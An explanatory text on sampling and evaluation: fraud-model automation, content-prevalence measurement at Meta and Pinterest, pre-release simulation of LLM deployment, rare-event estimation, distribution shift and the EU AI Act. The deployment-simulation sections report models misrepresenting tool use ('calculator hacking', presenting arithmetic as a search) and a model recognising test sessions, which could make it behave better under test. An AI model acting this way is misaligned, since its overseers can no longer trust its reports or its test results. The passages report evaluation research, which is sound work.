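Deng asks when a bank has enough evidence to let a model approve or block payments without human review. Labels that have had time to arrive, combined with today's scores, are never enough by themselves. Deng proves this by comparing two worlds in which the bank has exactly the same data, but the payments it approves automatically today are all legitimate in one and all fraudulent in the other. The labels that would distinguish the two worlds haven't arrived, so any guarantee about today's payments needs an assumption about how fast fraud can change.

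Deng's method makes that assumption explicit. The bank audits a random sample of payments, including ones it would approve automatically, and calculates an upper limit on the error rate from the audits whose outcomes are known. It then adds an allowance for each day of the evidence's average age:

upper limit today = upper limit from past audits + daily allowance × average age

The bank automates approval for a range of scores only if the upper limit on the fraud rate, plus the most that rate could have risen since the audits, is below the highest error rate it will accept. In one example from online payments, 85 of 6,643 audited payments were frauds, which gave an upper limit of 1.906% against a maximum of 2%. The audits were 15 days old on average, so automatic approval is justified only if the fraud rate could have risen by no more than about 0.006 percentage points a day, or 0.2 points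 a month.

In simulated audits of the same data, with a three-day delay before outcomes arrived, the bank could automate 84% of decisions if it assumed no change. Allowing for a rise of 0.02 points a day reduced this to 53%, and allowing for 0.05 points a day reduced it to 5%. The reduction is smaller when the evidence puts the error rate further below the maximum. For a synthetic set of bank-account applications, automation stayed at 99% even after allowing for a monthly rise equal to a tenth of the maximum error rate.

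More auditing helps only up to a point, because each audit of an automated decision takes up an analyst's time. With the same delay and no allowance for change, people had to review 27% of the online payments when the bank audited 5% of them, 23% when it audited 10%, and 38% when it audited 30%. The bank can't justify automating as much if it audits too few payments, but beyond a certain rate the audits add more reviews than they save.

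The bank can't estimate the right allowance from its data. Deng tried to do so from the earlier part of each dataset, but there were too few audits to give a useful figure. Deng therefore treats the allowance as a policy choice that the bank has to make before it sees the audit results.

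## What changes when the test cases are drawn from live use?

Banks struggle to test their fraud models because the records are old, the banks' own controls have filtered them, and reliable labels arrive late. A social media company measuring how much harmful content its users see has an easier task. It logs every view, and a reviewer can check any logged post against the rules without waiting for a complaint. The company can therefore sample directly from the deployment population and set each view's chance of selection. Stripe had to let some fraud through to get a sample like that. Enrichment works as intended for the social media company because it knows exactly which weights will correct for the enrichment.

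### Sampling views on Facebook and Instagram

Meta's *Prevalence*, a page on the company's transparency site, describes how it estimates the share of content views on Facebook and Instagram that showed something against its rules. Meta counts views instead of posts because one post may reach a million people and another nobody. The page's example is a prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity and sexual activity, which is a 95% confidence interval. A simple random sample would need about 730,000 labelled views to produce an interval that narrow.

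For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely. For instance, if people saw more violations in Groups than in their main feed, each view in Groups would have a higher chance of being selected.

Suppose Groups account for 10% of views, and 1.8% of those views show a violation, compared with 0.02% of views elsewhere. If reviewers label 5,000 views from Groups and 5,000 from elsewhere, then weight the results by each one's share of views, the estimate of overall prevalence has a standard error of 0.026 percentage points. Labeling 10,000 views sampled in their original proportions gives a standard error of 0.044 percentage points.

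When a violation is too rare for the sample to give a range, Meta publishes only an upper limit. For example, if reviewers found no violations in 7,500 random views, the 3/n rule would give a limit of 3/7,500, or 0.04%.

### Pinterest's daily estimate

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a more elaborate system, which the image-sharing site Pinterest had run every day for over a year. Each day, the population is every item that at least one person saw. If Cⱼ is the number of views of item j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks a given rule and 0 if it doesn't, then

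prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Instead of dividing items into strata, the system gives each one its own sampling weight:

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Here sⱼ is a risk score from the models Pinterest already uses to find bad content. An item's chance of selection depends only on its views when ν = 1 and γ = 0, and on its views times its risk score when both equal 1. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. An item that has no score yet gets the day's median score, so the sample can still include new content.

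To draw such a sample from tens of millions of items, the program picks a random number U between 0 and 1 for each item and calculates −log(U)/wⱼ, where wⱼ is the item's weight. It keeps the items with the smallest results, which tend to be those with large weights. The program only has to hold the current sample in memory.

A language model then labels the sample, following instructions that policy experts have reviewed. If pᵢ is the item's weight divided by the sum of all weights, the estimate is

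estimated prevalence = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

where the sums run over the sample. Dividing by p follows the same logic as Horvitz–Thompson weighting. When ν and γ are both 1, the views cancel out and each item counts roughly in proportion to one divided by its risk score.

Here is an invented sample of 1,000 items:

| Risk score | Items in the sample | Violations | Each item counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
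| 0.5 | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 900 | 1 | 20 |

Violations make up 4.1% of the sample. After weighting, they count as 40 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 100 out of a total of 200 + 18,000 = 18,200, so the estimated prevalence is 0.55%.

To build the confidence interval, the system calculates how much each item raises or lowers the estimate, (CᵢYᵢ − estimate × Cᵢ)/pᵢ, and derives the standard error from the spread of these values. In the example, the margin is 0.26 percentage points either way, compared with 0.46 for a sample of 1,000 items weighted only by views. But the only low-risk violation in the sample accounts for 70% of the estimated variance. Without it, the estimate would have been 0.44%, and with a second one, it would have been 0.66%.

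In production, Dobi and colleagues compared sampling by views and risk with sampling by views alone, using the same number of labels. For three types of violation, the risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8. The system labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each type, enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from week to week.

Because the weights are unequal, the number of labels needed falls by a smaller factor than the number of violations found rises. The invented sample contains about seven times as many violations as sampling by views alone would find, but it is only as precise as a sample drawn by views alone with about three times as many labels.

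A poor risk score should only widen the interval, so when Pinterest updates its risk model, it checks its system by running the measurement with the old scores, with the new ones, and sometimes with none. The estimates should agree within their margins of error, and a disagreement would suggest a mistake in the weights. The check is less likely to catch a new kind of violation that both risk models score as low-risk, because on most days the sample would contain none.

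Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. Reports are a self-selected sample, since many people don't report what they see and some of those who do had gone looking for it.

### Label errors and places nobody samples

Weights correct for uneven sampling but not for wrong labels, and when violations are rare, a few wrong labels can greatly distort the estimate. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the labeller catches 90% of violations but also wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless views. Measured prevalence is then 0.19%, because false alarms slightly outnumber the violations caught. If the true prevalence halves, the measured prevalence falls by only 24%.

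The formula that estimates prevalence from the share of flagged payments can also correct for the labeller's errors, but again only if the false-positive rate is known very precisely. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within half its value would take expert labels for about 15,000 harmless items. Dobi and colleagues describe the correction as optional, and in production they prefer to publish the uncorrected figure and monitor the labeller's error rates over time.

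They report that the language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers' and its F1 score within about 0.5%. Both metrics depend on the mix of cases in the test, so they are a poor guide to false alarms among ordinary items. Those false alarms also have the largest weights. In the invented sample, two wrong labels among the 900 low-risk items would raise the estimate from 0.55% to 0.77%. Meta sometimes has two people review the same view and a third settle disagreements.

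Content that can't enter the sample is a separate problem. Meta's measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and it excludes private conversations. No sample from the covered parts can show what happens in the rest. Wei and colleagues had a similar gap on Reddit, where the text of removed comments was missing.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

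Meta and Pinterest measure what has already happened. A company about to release a language model wants to know how often the model will misbehave next month. Like the bank, it can't sample data that doesn't exist yet, but it has last month's conversations with the previous model.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested a method that OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. They picked user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each message, and had the new model write the next reply. A second language model, the grader, marked each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hate speech or lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour was the forecast of its rate after release. After release, the same grader marked a sample of the model's real replies,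 giving a rate to compare with the forecast.

Graders make mistakes, but using the same one before and after release means that many of its mistakes affect both figures equally. The comparison is therefore a better test of the forecast than of the absolute rates.

The conversations were a uniform random sample, drawn only from users who let OpenAI use their data. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and requests that came through other software, so the forecasts describe only the remaining traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

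For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered its forecasts before looking at the results. The first version dates from 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before any of them inspected the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", an enriched test set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. It covers nine kinds of disallowed content, which gives 27 changes to predict over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

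The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%). In all five cases where only one method was right, it was the simulation. The sample is small, and only four of the cases come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, where the simulation was right in all four and the challenging prompts in two. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times.

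Forecasting the actual rate is harder. To get a rate from the challenging prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category that related three earlier models' scores on the prompts to their real rates. They also tried simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2. These are some of the results, as faults per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | Real rate, GPT-5.4 | Simulation | Challenging prompts | Real rate, GPT-5.2 |
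|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 88.7 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 35.2 | 1.7 | none | 11.0 |

The simulation beat the challenging prompts in six of nine categories. The registered statistical test also favoured it, but only narrowly (p = 0.047) after Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake that had made the challenging prompts look worse. Because they found the mistake after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final result as confirmation.

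The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2 in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall. Many of the two models' rates were close, so the assumption of no change was hard to improve on. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was closer in 8. This result is probably more useful, since a company mainly needs warning of large changes.

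OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports a median error of 1.5-fold across all the forecasts. If a fault occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were much greater. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation had predicted.

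To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay itself, for instance because a tool responded differently, or from chance. They also compared replays of GPT-5.2's conversations with replays of GPT-5.4's to measure the effect of changes in what users asked. The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold.

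For these releases, the previous model's conversations were a fairly good stand-in for the next model's. But the models were similar, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Rates also often varied more while a single model was in use than they did between one model and the next, so the researchers suspect that sampling only the most recent weeks would have worked better.

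Replays are hardest to make realistic when the model edits files or sends requests, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a second language model simulated the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. A third model, used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones, labelled the simulated session as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had no access to the conversation and code, the rate was 11.6%.

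OpenAI still uses the method. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts based on its staff's Codex sessions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from such sessions, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Recent conversations and public ones

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 random WildChat conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent ChatGPT conversations.

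Random sampling makes the replayed conversations representative of WildChat, but not of ChatGPT's users in 2026. Some of the extra error may still come from sampling. If a fault occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 will contain about five cases, and chance alone will typically shift the estimated rate by almost half.

WildChat was still useful. Its estimates were off by less than threefold on average in most categories, and they correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An outsider would also lack the model's private reasoning, which the graders for dishonest behaviour read along with its reply. Without that reasoning, the average error in those categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, although the difference could be due to chance.

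### What the challenging prompts can and can't measure

The challenging prompts are an enriched test set without weights. In the GPT-5.6 system card, its published report on the model's safety, OpenAI says that it made these tests difficult on purpose and that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

GPT-5.4's replies to the challenging prompts on sexual content broke the rules 6.7% of the time, about 60 times the 0.11% rate in live use. For violence, the failure rate on the challenging prompts was about 1,200 times the live rate, so no single conversion factor would work for both categories. The factor also changes between models within a category. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the live rate fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

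Pinterest also samples risky content more heavily, but it knows each item's chance of selection and can weight the results to correct for this. Challenging prompts can't be weighted this way because their chance of selection is unknown. Each was included because an earlier model failed on it, and nobody knows how many similar conversations it represents. Because the set reflects the weaknesses of earlier models, a new model can improve on those conversations and get worse elsewhere, or the reverse.

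The set also missed some large changes. Every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 passed all the challenging prompts on extremism, so their scores were identical, while the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000, fell to 0.8 and rose again to 4.6. These three changes account for half of the set's six wrong predictions.

Artificial test prompts have another weakness, which weights wouldn't fix even if they existed. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own sessions, it labelled 99% to 100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, test cases and real cases that look alike to the researcher are no longer exchangeable. Prompts taken from real conversations, including the challenging ones, should mostly avoid this problem.

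Challenging prompts are still useful. They can show which of two models better handles a particular set of known hard cases, and they can do so with relatively few prompts because failures are common enough to count. They can also cover dangers that ordinary traffic hardly ever contains, where even one failure would be serious. OpenAI still relies on targeted tests for that purpose. Its system card for GPT-5.5 reports their results separately from those that OpenAI describes as estimates from a production-like sample of user traffic.

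### Faults too rare to appear in a replay

A random sample can measure only faults that occur in it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues expected an audit of 700,000 replies to reliably find any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least about once in 35,000 replies. They predicted that no new kind would be more common than that. The audit found none, but it could have missed a rarer fault. OpenAI says known faults can be measured only if they occur in at least about 1 in 200,000 messages.

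A fault that occurs once in ten million replies has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million, but it could still matter after release. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the fault would occur about 250 times a day.

Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling for such faults in future, which would mean replaying risky conversations more often and then weighting the results. Suppose a fault occurs in 10 of every 100 million replies, and a risk score puts 90% of the conversations that trigger it into the riskiest 0.1% of traffic. Within that stratum, the fault occurs about once in 11,000 replies, so replaying 100,000 of its conversations would find about nine cases. Since the stratum is a thousandth of all traffic, weighting gives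 an overall rate of 9 in 100 million. This is slightly below the true rate because the remaining tenth of the cases would almost certainly go unseen. The method depends on having a score that can identify risky conversations before anyone has seen the fault.

Other researchers have applied the same idea to the randomness in a model's answers. A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that got a safe answer once may later get a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated the chance of a harmful answer to a given request. For some requests, a harmful answer took 10,000 or more attempts to appear.

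They used importance sampling. Instead of sampling answers from the original model, they sampled from an altered version that gives harmful answers more often, and gave each answer the weight

weight = probability of the answer under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as one-fiftieth of a case. The average weighted count of harmful answers is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate, provided that the altered model could produce every answer the original could. This is the same as requiring every case to have an inclusion probability above zero.

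The method matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 answers from the original model would contain a harmful one only about 5% of the time. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* proposes sampling only from the original model, without an altered one, and devoting more of the budget to partly written answers that are informative about the rare event.

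Each of these estimates applies to a single request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so they consider the estimate for one request a poor guide to behaviour in use. They had more success using estimates for a set of requests to predict the average and worst risk for untested requests.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies a different source of rarity, in which the inputs vary at random but the model's response to each one is fixed. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) also varies the inputs. It defines a fixed reference distribution of prompts, using a formula that turns random numbers into text, and estimates how often a prompt leads to an extremely long or repetitive answer.

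The method reaches the rare event in stages. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer of more than 1,000 words, one in ten of those produces more than 3,000, and one in ten of those more than 8,000. The chance of an answer longer than 8,000 words is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Each stage needs only enough prompts to estimate a probability of one in ten, so as few as 200 prompts in total can be enough.

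A fixed reference distribution lets researchers compare models fairly, because every model faces the same mix of prompts. But the estimates varied substantially when Eshra and colleagues changed the distribution. None of their distributions came from real users, and they say the results should not be read as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

*PosteriorBench* (2026) concerns how well researchers can sample from the rare cases in which a fault occurs. The closer a sampling method comes to the true mix of those cases, the more accurate the importance-sampling estimate can be. Such methods reduce the error from having too few cases, but the estimate still applies only to the distribution of prompts that the researcher chose.

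Even weighted samples of real conversations can't cover everything. Williams and colleagues point out that a new model may have abilities that old conversations don't bring out. For example, if a new model is the first that can make payments for users, last month's conversations will contain few or no requests that test this ability, however researchers sample them.

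## How can one check that the source data match the deployment population?

A bank cannot tell from its database alone whether next year's payments will resemble those already in it. If thieves change how they use the app, the model may catch far less app fraud, but cross-validation or a second stratified draw would give the same results as before because last year's records would not have changed.

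Comparing a sample with the full source data shows only how well the sample reproduces the result on that data. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) provides an example. Developers at Meta test a data-analysis agent on 519 questions written by the company's analysts. A full run takes about three hours, so She and Lin looked for a shorter test. They estimated each question's difficulty from 287 earlier runs, divided the questions into equal strata by difficulty, and kept the question nearest the middle of each. Over 287 later runs, the pass rate estimated from 200 such questions differed from the pass rate on all 519 by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions. But if the agent's users ask about things the analysts didn't think of, the short test and the full one can both give the wrong pass rate for deployment.

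Evidence of a mismatch has to come from outside the source data. The bank can look at how cases entered the source data, compare them with unlabelled deployment cases, or label some deployment cases. Each of these checks gives stronger evidence than the one before it but takes more work.

### How each case got into the data

For each kind of payment the model will handle, the bank can ask whether such a payment could have entered the database with the right label. Payments that the old system blocked could not have, and neither could transfers through a service that didn't exist when the data were collected.

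Comparing the number of records in the database with the number of actual cases can reveal gaps nobody thought of. Suppose customers attempted 12,000,000 payments last year and the database holds 11,640,000. Blocked payments account for 120,000 of the missing 360,000. The other 240,000 turn out to come from a smaller bank that the company bought in the spring, whose records nobody has merged. They are 2% of all payments, and no test set drawn from the database can include them. This check shows that a gap exists, but not how much it matters.

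The European Union Aviation Safety Agency also plans to require applicants to be able to trace where their data came from, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026). The data would count as representative if they follow a distribution that the applicant has prescribed for the system's inputs, and the agency expects statistical tests of the fit. This works for quantities such as speed and altitude, because engineers can state in advance what the system has to handle. A bank can't prescribe how thieves will behave, so it has to compare its database with the payments it observes.

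### Comparing one feature at a time

A bank can compare last year's payments with last week's without labels. For a numerical feature such as the amount, a common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. It is the largest difference between the two datasets in the share of cases below any given value. If 60% of last year's payments are under €50 and 45% of last week's are, the KS distance is at least 0.15.

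Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, studied a platform that serves language models to AI agents. They compared the lengths of about 2.2 million live requests and their answers, over four days, with those in five candidate test workloads. Four were recordings of agents working through benchmark tasks, and the fifth, WEKA, was a public recording of someone else's traffic.

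| Workload | KS distance, request length | KS distance, answer length |
|---|---|---|
| HWE-Bench | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| DeepSWE | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| CyberGym | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| HANDBOOK | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| WEKA | 0.22 | 0.21 |

None of the five matched the live traffic, though all four recordings came closer than WEKA. Anyone who had bought hardware based on the public recordings would have bought too little. When Gretz and colleagues replayed recordings made on the models they were about to deploy, the platform could handle only about half as many simultaneous sessions before performance degraded as it could with the public recordings.

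One recommendation is to record several benchmarks instead of relying on one. A mixture's KS distance from live traffic is never more than the weighted average of its parts' distances, and it can be much less if some parts have too many long requests and others too few. The weights still have to come from live traffic.

The size of the KS distance is more informative than a significance test. With 100 cases on each side, a distance is statistically significant only above about 0.19, so the test would find a significant difference only for WEKA among the workloads in the table. With 10,000 cases against 2.2 million, any distance above 0.014 is significant, including differences too small to affect any result.

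Datasets with matching lengths can still differ in something nobody measured. The agent sessions that Gretz and colleagues recorded all began with the same long block of text, so their router kept sending them to the few machines that had already processed it, while the others sat almost idle. Tests on WEKA hadn't exposed this fault because its sessions share no such opening, and comparing lengths wouldn't have exposed it either.

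### A benchmark built from a company's own requests

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from deployment data. Their company, T-Tech, runs language models for more than 200 internal applications, which gave them a pool of about 100,000 requests a month. They used the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far different samples were from the pool.

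| Sampling method | Diversity | Distance, application | Distance, request length | Distance, type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.653 | 0.001 | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Most different requests first | 0.944 | 0.683 | 0.295 | 0.019 |
| By template | 0.953 | 0.281 | 0.098 | 0.015 |

Random sampling matched the pool best, as expected, but much of the traffic consists of a few templates with different names and numbers filled in, so the sample was full of near-duplicates. The template method groups such requests and gives each group a share of the benchmark proportional to the square root of its size, which over-represents rare templates. Tsymboi and colleagues describe this as better coverage without a loss of representativeness, which seems too generous given the distance of 0.281 for applications.

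The square-root rule can change a score substantially. Suppose one template accounts for 10,000 requests and a model handles 90% of them well, while 100 rarer templates account for 100 requests each and the model handles 50% of those well. The true success rate is 70%. The square-root rule gives the common template only 9% of the benchmark, so the unweighted score is 54%. Weighting each template by its share of requests would restore the 70% if the sampled requests were typical of their templates. The method doesn't guarantee this, because it picks the most dissimilar requests within each template instead of drawing at random.

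A benchmark built from T-Tech's own traffic ranked two models differently from a public one. T-Tech's model beat a model about seven times its size by 69.6 to 65.8 on the in-house benchmark, but lost to it by 93.9 to 96.9 on a public Russian-language benchmark. Some of the in-house lead comes from training on the company's own requests, since a version trained without them scored 66.8. But T-Tech needs its model to handle requests like those.

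### Training a classifier to tell the two apart

Two datasets can agree on every feature taken singly and still differ. Suppose half of all payments are large and half go through the app, both in the database and last week:

| | Web, large | Web, small | App, large | App, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Last week | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

To catch such differences, the bank can mix equal numbers of payments from each source and train a second model to predict which source each payment came from. The same step produces weights for covariate shift. The bank then tests this classifier on payments held out from training. If the sources were alike, the classifier would be right about half the time. Here it would be right 80% of the time, because large web payments and small app payments mostly come from the database.

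The bank has to remove anything that trivially identifies the source, such as the date. It should then look at which features the classifier relied on, since a failed check doesn't prove that the test result is wrong. The mix may have changed only in features, such as country, that are unrelated to the model's errors.

A pass shows only that the recorded inputs are about equally common in both datasets, as far as this classifier can detect. The outcomes for the same inputs may still differ, as they did in the census records from West Virginia and Maryland.

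Rare classes make the problem worse. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent and every thief switches to a new method, the other 99.9% of payments stay the same. The best possible classifier for telling source data from deployment data would then have an area under the ROC curve of about 0.501, against 0.5 for guessing. The two datasets would seem to match almost perfectly, even though the fraud model might be catching no fraud.

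### Labelling 400 random cases

Only labelled deployment cases directly measure the model's performance in deployment. The usual margin-of-error formula gives the widest margin when the true figure is 50%, which for 400 random cases is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 400), or 4.9 points. The formula does not depend on the population's makeup, and the population's size hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample. For 250,000 random cases the margin would be 0.2 points, but the Facebook vaccination survey had that many responses every week and its estimate was 17 points too high.

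A huge database with a bias of one point can give a more accurate estimate than 400 random cases, whose typical error is up to 2.5 points. But the bank needs some random cases for comparison to tell whether the bias is one point or 17.

A random sample of 400 alerts estimates precision to within 5 points, but estimating recall that closely takes a random sample of 400 frauds. A random sample of 400 payments would contain no fraud about two-thirds of the time. The bank therefore has to sample payments by score, let through a few that it would normally block, and weight the results, which widens the margin somewhat.

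Suppose the bank obtains a random sample of 400 deployment frauds, half from the web and half from the app. The model catches 65% of them, plus or minus 4.7 points, compared with 84% on the test set. It still catches 90% of the web frauds, but only 40% of the app frauds, plus or minus 7 points, compared with 60% in the database. The mix of channels therefore explains only part of the drop, and reweighting the old test set wouldn't have been enough. A sample of this size probably wouldn't have shown a drop in recall of only 3 points.

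A random sample can also turn up cases that nobody thought to list. A kind of fraud that makes up 1% of the total has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 400.

All of this depends on labeling every case drawn. If investigators can't label 40 of the 400, those 40 alone leave the result uncertain by 10 percentage points. Replacing them with cases that are easier to label would reintroduce selection bias.

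The bank can run this check before it relies on the model, by letting the model score live payments while the old system still makes the decisions. Replayed conversations serve a similar purpose for language models. A single audit goes out of date. Gretz and colleagues treat live traffic as the benchmark once a system is running, because no recording fully matches it and users keep changing what they do.

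### What the EU's AI Act asks of test data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that score people's creditworthiness but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so Article 10 probably applies to a bank's credit model but not to its fraud model.

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible. The data must have "the appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends to use the system, and must take account of its geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. The Commission's non-binding summary omits the word "sufficiently", which makes the rule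 look stricter than it is.

These requirements don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets them to apply from 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU product laws. The amendment didn't change the wording on representativeness, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's comparison of the old and new text, *Article 10*, shows.

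The article measures representativeness against the intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. A test set therefore doesn't qualify merely because it mirrors its source database, which may itself be skewed. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) takes the same view, because scores on an unrepresentative test set won't indicate real-world performance. *Recital 67* of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends the requirement to labels and warns about bias in historical data and about feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs. A lender that knows outcomes only for the applicants its own model accepted has both problems.

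Can an enriched test set comply? Probably, if the provider weights the results. Article 10 doesn't demand real-life proportions, and it allows several datasets to meet the requirements in combination, so a provider could pair an enriched set with a small random sample from live use. An enriched set with only unweighted precision would be hard to defend, since that figure doesn't indicate real performance. (The article does mention "enrichment", but in a list of data-preparation steps such as labelling and cleaning, where the word normally means adding information to existing records.)

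It remains unclear what counts as "sufficiently" representative. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), a test of whether language models can judge compliance with the Act, includes the reasoning of legal experts who rated descriptions of AI systems. One expert thought compliance was unlikely, partly because the provider had used some places as proxies for others known to be different. The expert didn't give the lowest score because Article 10 "has few brightline requirements". Another rating was only moderate because the data left out suburban areas. The first problem is a failure of exchangeability and the second is a failure of coverage, and drawing a better sample from the same data would not fix either.

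Technical standards may eventually supply a threshold. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body, describes a draft European standard, prEN 18284, that will define metrics and methods for assessing representativeness. Systems that conform to a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one such standard for high-risk systems so far, on quality management.

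### What an evaluation report should state

Article 10 also expects providers to deal with the origin of their data, their assumptions about what the data represent, and any gaps. Most of this fits in a short table. For an enriched test set from a database of a million payments, including 1,000 frauds, the bank might write:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Card payments that the old system let through in March, with labels from disputes up to the end of May |
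| Strata | 400 frauds and 40,000 legitimate payments, at random within each class |
| Inclusion probabilities | 40% for frauds, 4% for legitimate payments |
| Assumed prevalence | 0.1%, the rate in the source data |
| Unweighted results | Recall 90%, precision 47% |
| Weighted results | Recall 90%, precision 8.3% (about 7.6% to 9.1%) |
| Known to be missing | Blocked payments, instant transfers, frauds that nobody disputed |

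With these entries, a reader can redo the calculation under other assumptions. For instance, a bank with half as much fraud could work out that its precision would be about 4.3% if its frauds and legitimate payments were otherwise similar. Without the unweighted figure, a reader who recounts the test set and gets 47% can't tell whether there is a mistake.

The last row is the easiest to leave out because nothing in the data shows that it is needed, but it can change the main result. If instant transfers make up 20% of next year's fraud and the 90% recall holds for the rest, overall recall could be from 72% to 92%.
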